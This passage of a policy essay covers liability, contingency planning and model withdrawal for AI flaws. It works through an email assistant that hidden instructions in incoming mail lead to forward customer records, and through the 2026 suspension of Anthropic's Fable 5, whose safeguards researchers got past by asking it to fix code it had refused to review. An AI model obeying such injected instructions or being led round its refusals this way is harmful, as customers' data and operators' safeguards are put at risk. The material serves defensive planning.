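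For the email assistant, the contract should replace "where possible" with commitments the company can check. The provider could promise to acknowledge a report within a day, and to block a demonstrated route for stealing data within a week or disable the affected function until it can. A promise to eliminate prompt injection would be worthless because no provider could keep it, but the provider could promise to measure the attack success rate with an agreed adaptive test and tell the company when the rate rises above a stated level.

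The company also needs access to the provider's logs after a suspected theft, since its own may show nothing. It needs notice before the model changes and permission to turn off tools without breaking the agreement. If the provider might close, the contract can require it to deposit the weights, training data and build instructions with a third party, which releases them to the company if the provider does close. The deposit is useful only if the company can find someone able to retrain the model.

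A large bank may obtain such terms, but a firm with 20 employees will usually have to accept the provider's standard ones. Someone who downloads an open-weight model typically does so under a licence that offers no warranty. Contracts therefore best protect those with bargaining power, which is a reason to put the minimum duties into law.

### Ability, knowledge or profit

The argument for tying the duty to ability starts from the premise that a duty protects people only if its holder can carry it out. Each layer of the system has someone who can change it, so that party should have the duty for that layer. Cost points the same way. Suppose a developer could train a model to resist most hidden instructions for £500,000, while 2,000 operators would otherwise spend £5,000 each on filters. The developer's repair would cost a twentieth as much. (These figures are invented.)

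The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of layers but not of every flaw, because a party that can change the weights may still be unable to remove the vulnerability to prompt injection. Ability also depends on earlier choices. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer replace the copies others hold, so if its duty depended on its present ability, publishing would reduce its duty. It is fairer to judge ability at the moment of release, when the developer could still filter the training data, test the worst case or keep the weights private. After release, it cannot be obliged to repair every copy, but it can still publish warnings and better versions.

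The company operating the assistant knows which records the assistant can read and what it can do with them, and the developer usually doesn't. If whoever knows the stakes can best weigh a quick update against the risk of an outage, the company should decide whether to install the update, restrict the assistant or switch it off.

That conclusion seems right for the decision, but the company may not be able to judge the flaw. DSIT cites a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, in which 47% had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI and another 13% were unsure. A company without such practices needs the developer's warning before its knowledge of the use helps much. But if knowing about a risky use creates a duty, the developer has an incentive not to ask about it. The European Union limits this incentive by making manufacturers assess any use they could reasonably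 foresee, as well as the one they intended.

People who argue from profit hold that those who gain from a risky activity shouldn't leave its costs to others, and that a seller who has to pay for repairs will try harder to prevent flaws. Both premises are plausible, but they concern who should pay for a fix, not who can make one. A reseller may earn more from the assistant than anyone else and still be unable to change its weights. Profit can also be indirect. A chip maker may give models away because people buy chips to run them, and the company that uses the assistant gains by saving its employees' time.

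Product liability can make sellers pay for damage without requiring them to do the patching themselves. Under a separate EU directive, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by missing security updates even if it was not at fault. Only individuals can claim compensation under that directive, so a company that bought the product would have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses.

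The best division of responsibility assigns each repair to the party that can change the affected layer at the time of release, and leaves decisions about use to the operator. Those who earn money from the product should bear most of the cost. The duty to warn should apply regardless of who controls the model or earns money from it, because a party can report a known flaw without doing either. ETSI comes close to this division. Its main weakness is that it explicitly requires a contingency plan only from the developer, although the operator controls many of the measures that work without new weights.

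### Objections from small and open-source developers

Smaller developers object that such duties cost them proportionately more. A firm with ten customers needs much the same adaptive test as a large laboratory that can spread the cost over millions. In DSIT's consultation, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered the question expected financial or other effects from the code, though very few gave figures. Some doubted they could find people with the right skills. DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security.

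That may be true in total, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the developer pays for the security while its customers would suffer most of the harm from the attack. Sharing tests and repair tools would help more, and so would limiting the duty to what a small firm can do promptly, such as warning its customers and switching off a dangerous function. A small firm's customers need these protections as much as a large firm's do. If the firm cannot afford even these, it probably shouldn't sell an assistant with access to customer records.

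Volunteers who publish models have a stronger case against a duty to supply patches. They didn't ask anyone to rely on their work, cannot see who uses it and may have no money for another training run. If the law required five years of patches, many would stop publishing, and the public would lose models that others can inspect and repair. DSIT accepted part of this argument. It acknowledged that some of its requirements for developers may not suit open-source models, and it dropped a rule about telling end-users about extra model functions because open-source developers would have struggled to follow it.

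The European Union leaves most of the work to companies that build free components into products they sell. This is reasonable because those companies earn the money and know more about how the components are used. But an unpaid maintainer may be the only person who understands how a model was trained, and a company that depends on the model may discover this only when it needs a fix. Before choosing a free model, a company should find out whether it could retrain the model itself, pay the maintainer to do so, or switch to another one.

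The argument is much weaker from a large company that releases open weights to sell cloud services, chips or a paid version. Such a company has the staff to test attacks, publish advisories and train a corrected version, and it released the weights knowing it couldn't recall them. An exemption meant for volunteers should therefore depend on more than whether the download is free.

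## What a contingency plan should cover

The company running the email assistant will have to carry out much of the contingency plan, whoever is required to write it. The company may believe it already has such a plan under another name. The table compares a contingency plan with three documents that companies often have.

| Document | What sets it off | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Patch schedule | An update is available | Staff test and install it on time |
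| Incident response plan | Someone has attacked the system, or staff suspect it | Staff stop the attack, find out what happened and remove the cause |
| Disaster recovery plan | A service has failed, or data are missing or corrupt | Staff restore the service from a known good state |
| Contingency plan | A flaw is known and no adequate update can arrive in time, whether or not anyone has attacked | The work continues at an acceptable risk until a repair or replacement arrives |

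A contingency plan and an incident response plan use many of the same people and switches, but they differ most when responders try to remove the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) moves from containing an attack to eradicating its cause and then restoring the service. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives example deadlines for a critical incident: 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to eradicate the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Nobody can eradicate a model's susceptibility to hidden instructions in four hours. After containing the attack, the response team would have no next step, possibly for months, and the contingency plan covers that period. The contingency plan can also start before any incident, for example when a researcher publishes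 an attack that works on the company's version.

### The case for deciding in advance

The argument for having a plan has four premises:

1. Some flaws will have no adequate update in time.
2. Attackers can exploit such a flaw until someone repairs it or restricts the system.
3. Measures chosen in advance are faster and less damaging than improvised ones.
4. Preparing them costs little compared with the harm they prevent.

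If all four hold, anyone who depends on the system should choose the measures before they need them.

Some updates will be missing or late because of prompt injection, copies that developers cannot reach and devices that need fresh approval, and a contingency plan could make this more common. A developer with a filter ready may put off retraining, and a manager who has approved a workaround may stop asking for the repair. This is a real danger because a workaround is usually cheaper than a repair, at least at first. A plan can reduce the danger by applying only when a named person has recorded why no adequate update can be installed, and by giving every measure an expiry date. Charging the cost of the workaround to whoever is postponing the update also helps. For example, if staff spend three hours a day approving an AI assistant's replies because the IT department has not tested the new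 weights, the IT department's budget should cover those hours. These measures put no pressure on an outside developer, so the contract needs terms that do.

While the flaw stays open, the people who depend on the system need a warning, but attackers may read it too. OWASP advises organisations to remove details of their architecture, internal prompts and interfaces from public view while they contain an attack. They can do this and still tell customers which function to switch off, because customers don't need to know the wording that defeats the assistant. Secrecy is most valuable when few people know of an attack and a provider can soon fix it for everyone. It helps little against prompt injection in general, which attackers already know about, and it does harm where operators have to protect themselves. If the company can switch the function off itself, it can restrict the assistant first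 and explain afterwards.

The claim that prepared measures work faster and do less damage has the weakest evidence. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a framework for restricting AI models already in use. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software glitch. This shows how quickly an automated system can do damage, but not that a plan would have prevented the loss. They also cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said preparation had helped to cut red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot. The time Microsoft needed to involve the right teams over EchoLeak also suggests that preparation helps. None of these anecdotes compares a planned response with an improvised one.

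A contingency plan should establish in advance who may restrict the assistant, whether the switch works and how staff will answer the mail without it. Finding this out takes about as long before an attack as during one, but during an attack each hour gives the attacker more attempts. Staff without a plan may also know of only one switch, and so have to choose between shutting down the whole assistant and leaving it running.

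A prepared measure may not work against a given attack. For example, withholding permission to send mail did not protect Copilot from EchoLeak. Filters also fail, as Nasr and colleagues showed, and adding more helps less than it seems to because they can miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together let through only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if their misses are identical. A plan therefore needs more than one control to choose from, including at least one that works without recognising the attack, such as withholding a permission.

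Small firms object mainly to the cost. For organisations with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people who mostly have other jobs. In a firm of 20, that is a quarter to a third of the staff. Such a firm can manage with a single page that names the switch, the people who may use it, the provider's emergency contact and how to answer mail by hand. As an illustration, if the page takes 16 working hours to write and the firm spends 12 hours a year practising, at £25 an hour the plan costs £700 in its first year. If a theft of customer records would cost £50,000, the plan pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by 1.4 percentage points. If the assistant can read only public product information, even the single page may not be worth writing.

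### Graded restrictions

O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, such as a hosted model that turns out to help people design a pathogen. They expected developers to hesitate before shutting down a model that many customers relied on, so they listed milder restrictions that a company could impose early as a precaution. The right-hand column applies their five groups to the email assistant.

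| What the developer restricts | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected attackers, or serve only approved customers | Read mail only from known customers |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Cap the records read and replies sent per hour |
| Capabilities | Shorten the text the model can take in, reset sessions, filter outputs, limit autonomy | Start afresh with each email, so that one message cannot influence the next reply |
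| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, limit tools, offer a narrower model | Draft replies but not send them |
| All access | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or destroy it | Staff answer the mail themselves |

A developer can combine the groups. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people then build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services.

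A second fictional case shows how approved lists can fail. Attackers use a leaked model to develop prompt injections faster than another company can block them. That company considers keeping its service open only to approved customers but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The email assistant has the same weakness if it reads mail only from known customers, since an attacker who takes over a customer's mailbox can send the hidden line from it.

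The company has to judge each restriction by the route the attack takes and the work the restriction would interrupt, so the most drastic measure is not always the most useful. For example, removing the model's permission to send email protects better against instructions hidden in a message than shortening the text the model can read, and it is less disruptive than refusing mail from strangers.

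O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are largely unenforceable for models anyone can download, but a company that runs such a model on its own servers can impose nearly all of them on itself.

### What later frameworks and companies offer

The two 2025 frameworks are written for security teams, including those at companies that use AI but don't develop it. OWASP gives separate advice for attacks on an AI system, on its supply chain and on an outside model provider. If the provider is attacked, the customer should revoke its access keys, limit or suspend its requests to the provider, and recheck the answers it received during the attack, perhaps with another provider's model.

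In OWASP's severity rating, responders score an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact, and the highest score becomes the overall rating. If an assistant answers every email correctly but leaks the customer database, the incident might score 1 for function and 4 for data. It would then be rated critical, whereas averaging the scores would understate the severity of the leak.

The Coalition for Secure AI gives more detail on containment, which it varies with the design of the system. If the model has a memory, responders reset it. If the model looks things up in a collection of documents, they quarantine the suspect source. If it can act, they disable its tools. But the coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection is less suitable for the hidden line. It chooses a response according to how the instruction arrived:

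- If a user typed it, the team suspends the session and a person reviews it.
- If it came in retrieved material, the team filters or removes that material.
- If it was in the agent's own configuration, the team takes the agent offline.

For this flaw, the coalition's general advice to disable an agent's tools is better than its playbook. The playbook calls for removing retrieved material, which presumably includes emails, but after one email is removed the assistant can still send mail when a reworded one arrives. The playbook also detects attacks by scanning for known patterns, which an adaptive attacker will avoid.

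OWASP's recovery options for a model compromised through its supply chain come closest to a contingency plan. An affected organisation can replace the model, roll it back, retrain it or restrict its use, with output filters and extra monitoring in the meantime. Neither framework sets a limit on how long an organisation should rely on such interim measures.

Later work has looked more at prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe guidelines for generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines set out ten incident categories, four severity levels and four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once its models reach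 stated dangerous capabilities. They compare their focus on prevention to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas a contingency plan for an unfixed flaw is closer to a fire escape.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish policies of this kind, and New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues match these policies only to the prevention and monitoring phases. A customer who reads one may learn which capabilities the developer considers too dangerous, but probably not which functions it would switch off, or how soon, if a prompt injection had no fix. Some promises are even vaguer and give customers nothing to plan around. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to deal with security vulnerabilities in a timely way.

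Companies' past actions are more informative. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI has blocked access from Italy, blocked individual IP addresses and withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. OpenAI's timeline of the GPT-4o rollback shows how long one such change took. These cases show that a provider can block access and withdraw or roll back a product, but not what would make it do so. A customer has to ask about that before signing the contract.

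### Inventory, triggers and decision-makers

When a warning arrives, the company first has to find out whether it applies. The inventory should show within minutes which model versions the company runs, where they run and what they can access. Sotiropoulos would include every customised version of a chatbot, its software libraries and interfaces, and the components that fetch documents for it. OWASP emphasises non-human identities, the accounts that software uses to log in. For the email assistant, that account may be the most important entry, because disabling it can cut off the assistant's access to the mailbox and the database even if nobody can change the assistant itself.

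A trigger is an event that puts the plan into effect. Some triggers can act automatically. For example, the mail server can hold a message if the assistant tries to send several customers' details to an address the company has never written to. A person has to judge other events, such as a published attack on a similar but not identical model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alerts, and they recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for drastic measures. A false alarm that holds one email for ten minutes does little harm, but one that shuts down the whole service is expensive and makes people reluctant to act next time.

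The plan also has to name who decides. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, the legal department is consulted and the communications staff are told. That is sensible in office hours, but at night the legal consultation alone could use up OWASP's 15 minutes. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, the chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the night team shuts down a misbehaving model without further authorisation, as the plan allows.

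Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Similarly, anyone on duty could be allowed to stop the email assistant from sending mail, since that is easy to reverse, but only a named manager could turn sending back on. A mistaken stop would then waste some staff time, while a mistaken restart would require a second person to make an error.

### Compensating controls and fallbacks

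A compensating control can make an attack less likely to succeed, less harmful or easier to notice. Removing a permission can block a route of attack altogether, a cap on the number of records the assistant can read limits the harm, and logging only helps people notice the attack. The plan should state which of these each control does, because a company with four kinds of logging may feel well protected and still lose its database in the first email attack that succeeds.

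Human approval is one of the most useful controls, but its timing matters. Sotiropoulos distinguishes an override, which lets staff cancel something the system has done, from manual release, which requires their approval before the system acts. An override is enough for a chatbot that books appointments, because someone can cancel a wrong booking. An email containing customer records cannot be recalled, so the assistant needs manual release. He also warns against designs that condition people to click "approve" without reading. The approval screen could, for instance, show the recipient's address and any customer data in the draft before the button appears.

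When controls limit what the assistant can do, a fallback takes over the work it stops doing. O'Brien and colleagues list an earlier model, ordinary software and human operators as fallbacks. An earlier model helps only if it lacks the flaw. Another developer's model may have the same flaw and will make different mistakes, so the company should test the substitute on its own mail before the substitute is needed, and again after major updates.

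White text hidden on a white background doesn't affect staff who answer emails by hand, but they are slow. If the company receives 200 emails a day and each takes five minutes to answer, the work takes more than 16 hours a day, enough to occupy two full-time employees. The plan needs to name the staff who will take over, or it is a weak fallback. Ordinary software can handle some of the work, for example by sending a fixed acknowledgement that tells customers to expect a slower reply.

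### Warnings and evidence

The plan should cover how to notify both customers and employees. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers keep lists of customers grouped by how much depends on the service, so that they can phone a crisis helpline before they email ordinary subscribers. The company's employees need to know what has changed and why. Without an explanation, some might try to get around the restriction, such as by pasting customers' messages into a public chatbot. Templates approved in advance save time, and OWASP recommends a single spokesperson so that the company doesn't contradict itself.

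The company should also preserve evidence, because the same email may not produce the same reply twice. Investigators need the original message, the system prompt, the model version, the exact reply and a log of every tool the assistant used. Keeping all of that permanently would create a second store of customer data that could be stolen. Sotiropoulos advises against routinely logging full conversations. One compromise is to keep only times, identifiers and tool calls in normal operation and save the full text of suspicious messages once a trigger fires.

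A contingency plan should call for removing the assistant's permission to send first, then copying the evidence, and only then resetting or restoring anything. Removing the permission destroys no evidence, and waiting for a copy would give the attacker more time. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking forensic copies before containment, which is right for most other measures because resetting the assistant's memory or restoring a backup can destroy traces of the attack.

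### Restoring, rehearsing and ending the measures

A company's backup of a known good state can include only the parts of the AI system it holds. Sotiropoulos recommends that a company renting access to a model back up its system prompts, templates, reference documents and settings, because it has no weights to copy. He says a company with its own weights should also keep the exact weights file, any adapter and the matching version of the serving software. He notes that a good state is harder to preserve for models that keep learning in use, and that after some attacks the developer may have to train a new model.

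A newly published attack may also work on last month's tested copy, so each backup needs a list of the flaws known to affect it. Restoring a backup can also undo temporary restrictions made under the contingency plan. If the company removes the assistant's permission to send email on Monday, then restores Sunday's settings on Tuesday, the assistant may be able to send email again. The last step of any restoration should be to check that every temporary restriction is still in place.

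Rehearsals catch mistakes like this one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing a different scenario every quarter and running practical drills that time the team's response. For the assistant, a good drill would be to send it a harmless hidden instruction from an outside account on a weekday evening. The company would learn whether anyone notices, whether the person on duty can find the switch, and whether mail stops going out. A separate half-day without the assistant would show whether the staff can cope with the volume.

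The plan should also include conditions for ending the measures, decided before people tire of them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, before a dangerous model returns to service. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum uptime could push a developer to restore the model too soon, and suggest that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring functions in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at key stages.

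A partial repair makes the decision harder. Suppose attackers make 600 attempts a month and the company will accept an average of one breach every 100 months. Attacks must then succeed no more than once in 60,000 attempts, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 180,000 test attempts without a success. Few companies could run such a test. Restoring functions separately is more realistic. The assistant could resume sending opening hours and delivery times without approval, in a mode with no access to customer records, while every other reply still needs approval.

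### A worked plan for the email assistant

Suppose a security researcher publishes a hidden instruction that makes the assistant forward customer records. The company tries it on a test mailbox, and it works. No adequate update will arrive for 30 days. The plan depends on where the assistant runs:

| Part of the plan | Hosted by the provider | Self-hosted on open weights | Old offline system |
|---|---|---|---|
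| Inventory | Product, reported model version, connected mailboxes and records | Fingerprint of the weights, original model, adapter, vLLM version | The same details on paper, with the location of the backup media |
| Trigger | The attack works and the provider cannot fix it the same day | The attack works and the company cannot test better weights the same day | The attack works |
| First measure, within 15 minutes | Administrator revokes the permission to send | Person on duty disables the sending tool | Mail relay holds everything the assistant sends |
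| Other routes out | Ask the provider to turn off outside images and links; if it refuses, keep outside mail away from the assistant | Strip images and links from the output | Relay removes images and links |
| Fallback | Staff send the drafts; a second provider is ready | Staff send the drafts; a second model is ready | Staff release held messages at the relay |
| Evidence | Ask for the provider's logs at once | Copy the logs, prompts and weights | Copy the relay's log and the machine's disk |
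| Review | After 7 days, then at 30 | After 7 days, then at 30 | At 30 days, with a date for replacing the system |

In all three forms, someone also limits the assistant's database account to the record of the customer whose email it is answering. This helps only if the mail system can detect forged sender addresses.

The following figures are illustrative. Attackers send 20 malicious emails a day, each with a 1% chance of success. Over 30 days that is 600 attempts and, on average, 600 × 0.01 = 6 breaches. The delay before the company stops automatic sending makes a large difference:

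| Automatic sending stops after | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 0.2 | 18% |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 76% |
| 30 days | 6 | 99.8% |

The calculation again assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody notices the first breach and reacts. One breach may also be enough to take the whole database, in which case the other five add little harm.

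Once automatic sending is off, a hidden instruction can no longer make the assistant send anything without an employee's approval. If the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and an employee needs a minute to check and send each one, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, or 100 hours over the 30 days. At £25 an hour, that costs £2,500. The measure is worth the money if an average breach would cost more than about £420, which the theft of a customer list almost certainly would. Answering every email by hand, at five minutes each, would cost £12,500.

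Employees will miss some attacks. If they approve one malicious reply in 20, the expected number of breaches over the month is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is about 26%. The plan therefore also limits the database account, so that an employee who approves a bad reply releases one customer's details instead of thousands.

The company could save money by requiring approval only for replies that contain customer data. If a quarter of replies do, the cost falls to £625. But software would have to recognise the data, and a hidden instruction could make the assistant disguise it, for instance by spelling out account numbers in words. The cheaper version is reasonable once the database limit is in place and tested, but not on the first day.

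After seven days, the named manager checks whether the provider or developer has kept to its date, how many suspicious emails have arrived and whether the staff are keeping up. If a repair arrives within the 30 days, the company tests it with reworded attacks and a sample of its own mail before any reply goes out unchecked. If none arrives, the manager can keep the assistant as a drafting tool, pay for another 30 days of checking, switch to the substitute model or withdraw the assistant. Extending the measures requires a new signature and a new date, so they cannot continue by default.

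## Withdrawing a model that has not been fixed

If the company withdraws its own email assistant, only its staff and customers notice. When a developer withdraws a hosted model, everyone who built on it loses it at once. Withdrawal can take several forms, which differ mainly in whether and how the model can return:

| Measure | What happens | How the model can return |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The provider stops answering requests but keeps the model ready | The provider restores access |
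| Removal from the market | The provider stops offering the model, and customers move to another | The provider relaunches it |
| Decommissioning | The provider destroys the weights and the systems and data that go with them | Only by training it again |
| Ban on redeployment | The provider keeps the model offline until an independent reviewer approves its return | The reviewer approves |

O'Brien and colleagues list the last three and add that removal may have to include earlier versions if nobody knows whether those share the flaw. Decommissioning is rarely a good response to a security flaw because it also destroys the weights, which researchers need to study and repair the flaw. Keeping the weights offline cuts off customers just as completely, though someone could still steal them.

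All of these measures become more disruptive as people come to depend on the model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Hardly anyone had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

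Suspending the email assistant in its first week would cost the company little, because the people who used to answer the mail are still there. Two years later they may have other jobs, and the company would have to hire replacements. Removal also becomes more expensive over time, since more prompts, filters and connections need retesting with a new model. Withdrawing a model early is therefore cheapest, but that is also when the developer knows least about how serious the flaw is. Decommissioning prevents the company from returning to the old model if the new one does the work badly. Under a ban on redeployment, the company can't tell how long its temporary arrangements must last.

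A cautious developer may also lose customers to a less cautious one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool the losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules to keep out free riders.

Planned retirements avoid much of the disruption of withdrawing a model. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop six models on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each, giving customers a month to test the alternatives. A provider withdrawing a model because of a dangerous flaw can rarely give that much notice.

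### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the first days, partly from anonymous sources on both sides.

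| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
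| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred foreign nationals from the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

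Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the researchers' report at Anthropic's invitation, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The model refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to fix the code. The flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers, and turning the model's answers into test scripts took several manual steps.

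Fable 5 returned to service with the new classifier trained to block this technique. Anthropic mentions no change to the model's weights. When the service blocks a request, it tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier may therefore do little to stop someone from finding those flaws, though it does more to keep people from using the stronger model to find harder ones.

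Anthropic also set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, began creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. It is hard to tell whether the classifier or the promises ended the suspension. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the promises probably mattered a good deal.

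### The two sides' cases

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, in his account, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards separating a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted abilities, and Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks wrote that the government "reluctantly" issued the order only after he refused, and that it wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

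This is a strong case if Sacks describes the request accurately. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so a voluntary pause would have disrupted few customers. Anthropic was judging the severity of a flaw in its own product, and officials may have had information they couldn't share. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

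Anthropic's 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Before release, outside testers and government bodies had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so recalling a model over one would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

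Many security professionals agreed and asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former chief security officers. The signatories argued that reviewing code is defensive work and that removing the model would leave defenders with worse tools while attackers kept theirs. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security startup, thought the letter contradicted itself. Its claims are in tension, because a model that offers attackers nothing special is unlikely to be indispensable to defenders. Both can be true only if the safeguards block most of the offensive ability and let most of the defensive ability through.

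### How serious the flaw has to be

Withdrawal is justified if the flaw lets people do serious harm that they could not do about as easily with other tools, no narrower restriction would work in time, and the harm prevented outweighs what users lose. The public evidence on Fable 5 is weakest on the first condition, because a jailbreak that helps someone repair known software flaws is far less serious than one that finds and exploits new flaws in a bank's systems.

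A narrow jailbreak can justify withdrawing a model if its one use is catastrophic, such as producing a working recipe for a pathogen, while a general jailbreak may not if it produces only mildly offensive text. Generality still matters because the consequences of a general jailbreak are harder to predict and a filter against it is harder to write. Sacks argued that any bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon is serious, but his argument assumes that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, and Anthropic says it did not.

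Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that nobody needed Fable 5 to get the reported results. It doesn't fully settle whether the bypass gives attackers something new, because the same wording might also work on unfamiliar code that weaker models fail on. A decisive test would run the bypass on difficult targets and compare the results with those of the unrestricted Mythos 5 and of rival models.

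### Whether rival models matter

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That comparison concerns the model's maximum ability. Anthropic and the signatories of the open letter instead compared what this particular bypass had been shown to unlock with what other models could do. Their comparison is the better basis for deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5, unless there is good reason to think that attackers will soon unlock the rest of the model's abilities.

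The harm that a withdrawal prevents each day is roughly

r · s · (1 − a) · H.

Here r is the number of serious attackers a day, s is the share for whom the flaw works, a is the share of those who would succeed anyway with another tool, and H is the average damage. Suppose ten attackers a day try, the flaw works for half, and each success does £1 million of damage. If 95% of them could use another model instead, withdrawal prevents £250,000 of damage a day. If only 20% could, it prevents £4 million. With a million users who each lose £1 a day from the withdrawal, it is worthwhile only in the second case. (All these figures are invented.)

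Good substitutes make a withdrawal less useful, but they also reduce what honest users lose. In the case of the hidden line, though, rival models are no reason to keep the email assistant running, because only the company's own assistant can leak its records.

### Whether a partial restriction was workable

Barring only foreign nationals from Fable 5 was not workable on the evening of 12 June, and it would have been a poor security measure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that it would have left American criminals with access while shutting out British or French defenders, and attributes the choice to restrict by nationality to the export statute. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such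 controls, a provider could keep more people connected under a similar order, but it would have to collect sensitive information about every user.

Restricting access by organisation was easier. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter of 26 June, which let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. This suited a model with a small number of known customers, but not one on sale to the public.

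For Fable 5, restricting one function would probably have been better than restricting who could use the model. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all code-repair requests to an older model while it trained a narrower classifier. Programmers would have lost much of what they paid for, but people using Fable 5 to write or analyse documents would have noticed little. A government can't design a filter for a model it doesn't run, especially in 90 minutes, so this kind of restriction needs the developer's cooperation.

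### Who should decide

Developers know their models best, but they lose money when they withdraw one. Amazon had found the bypass, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main computing suppliers. A government can act against a developer's commercial interest and may have intelligence that the developer lacks. The government should therefore probably make the final decision about dangers to the public, provided that it has evidence that someone can check.

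Outsiders could check very little about the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the government based it on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said no review by other departments had taken place or was required. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had met White House officials and that President Trump approved the decision.

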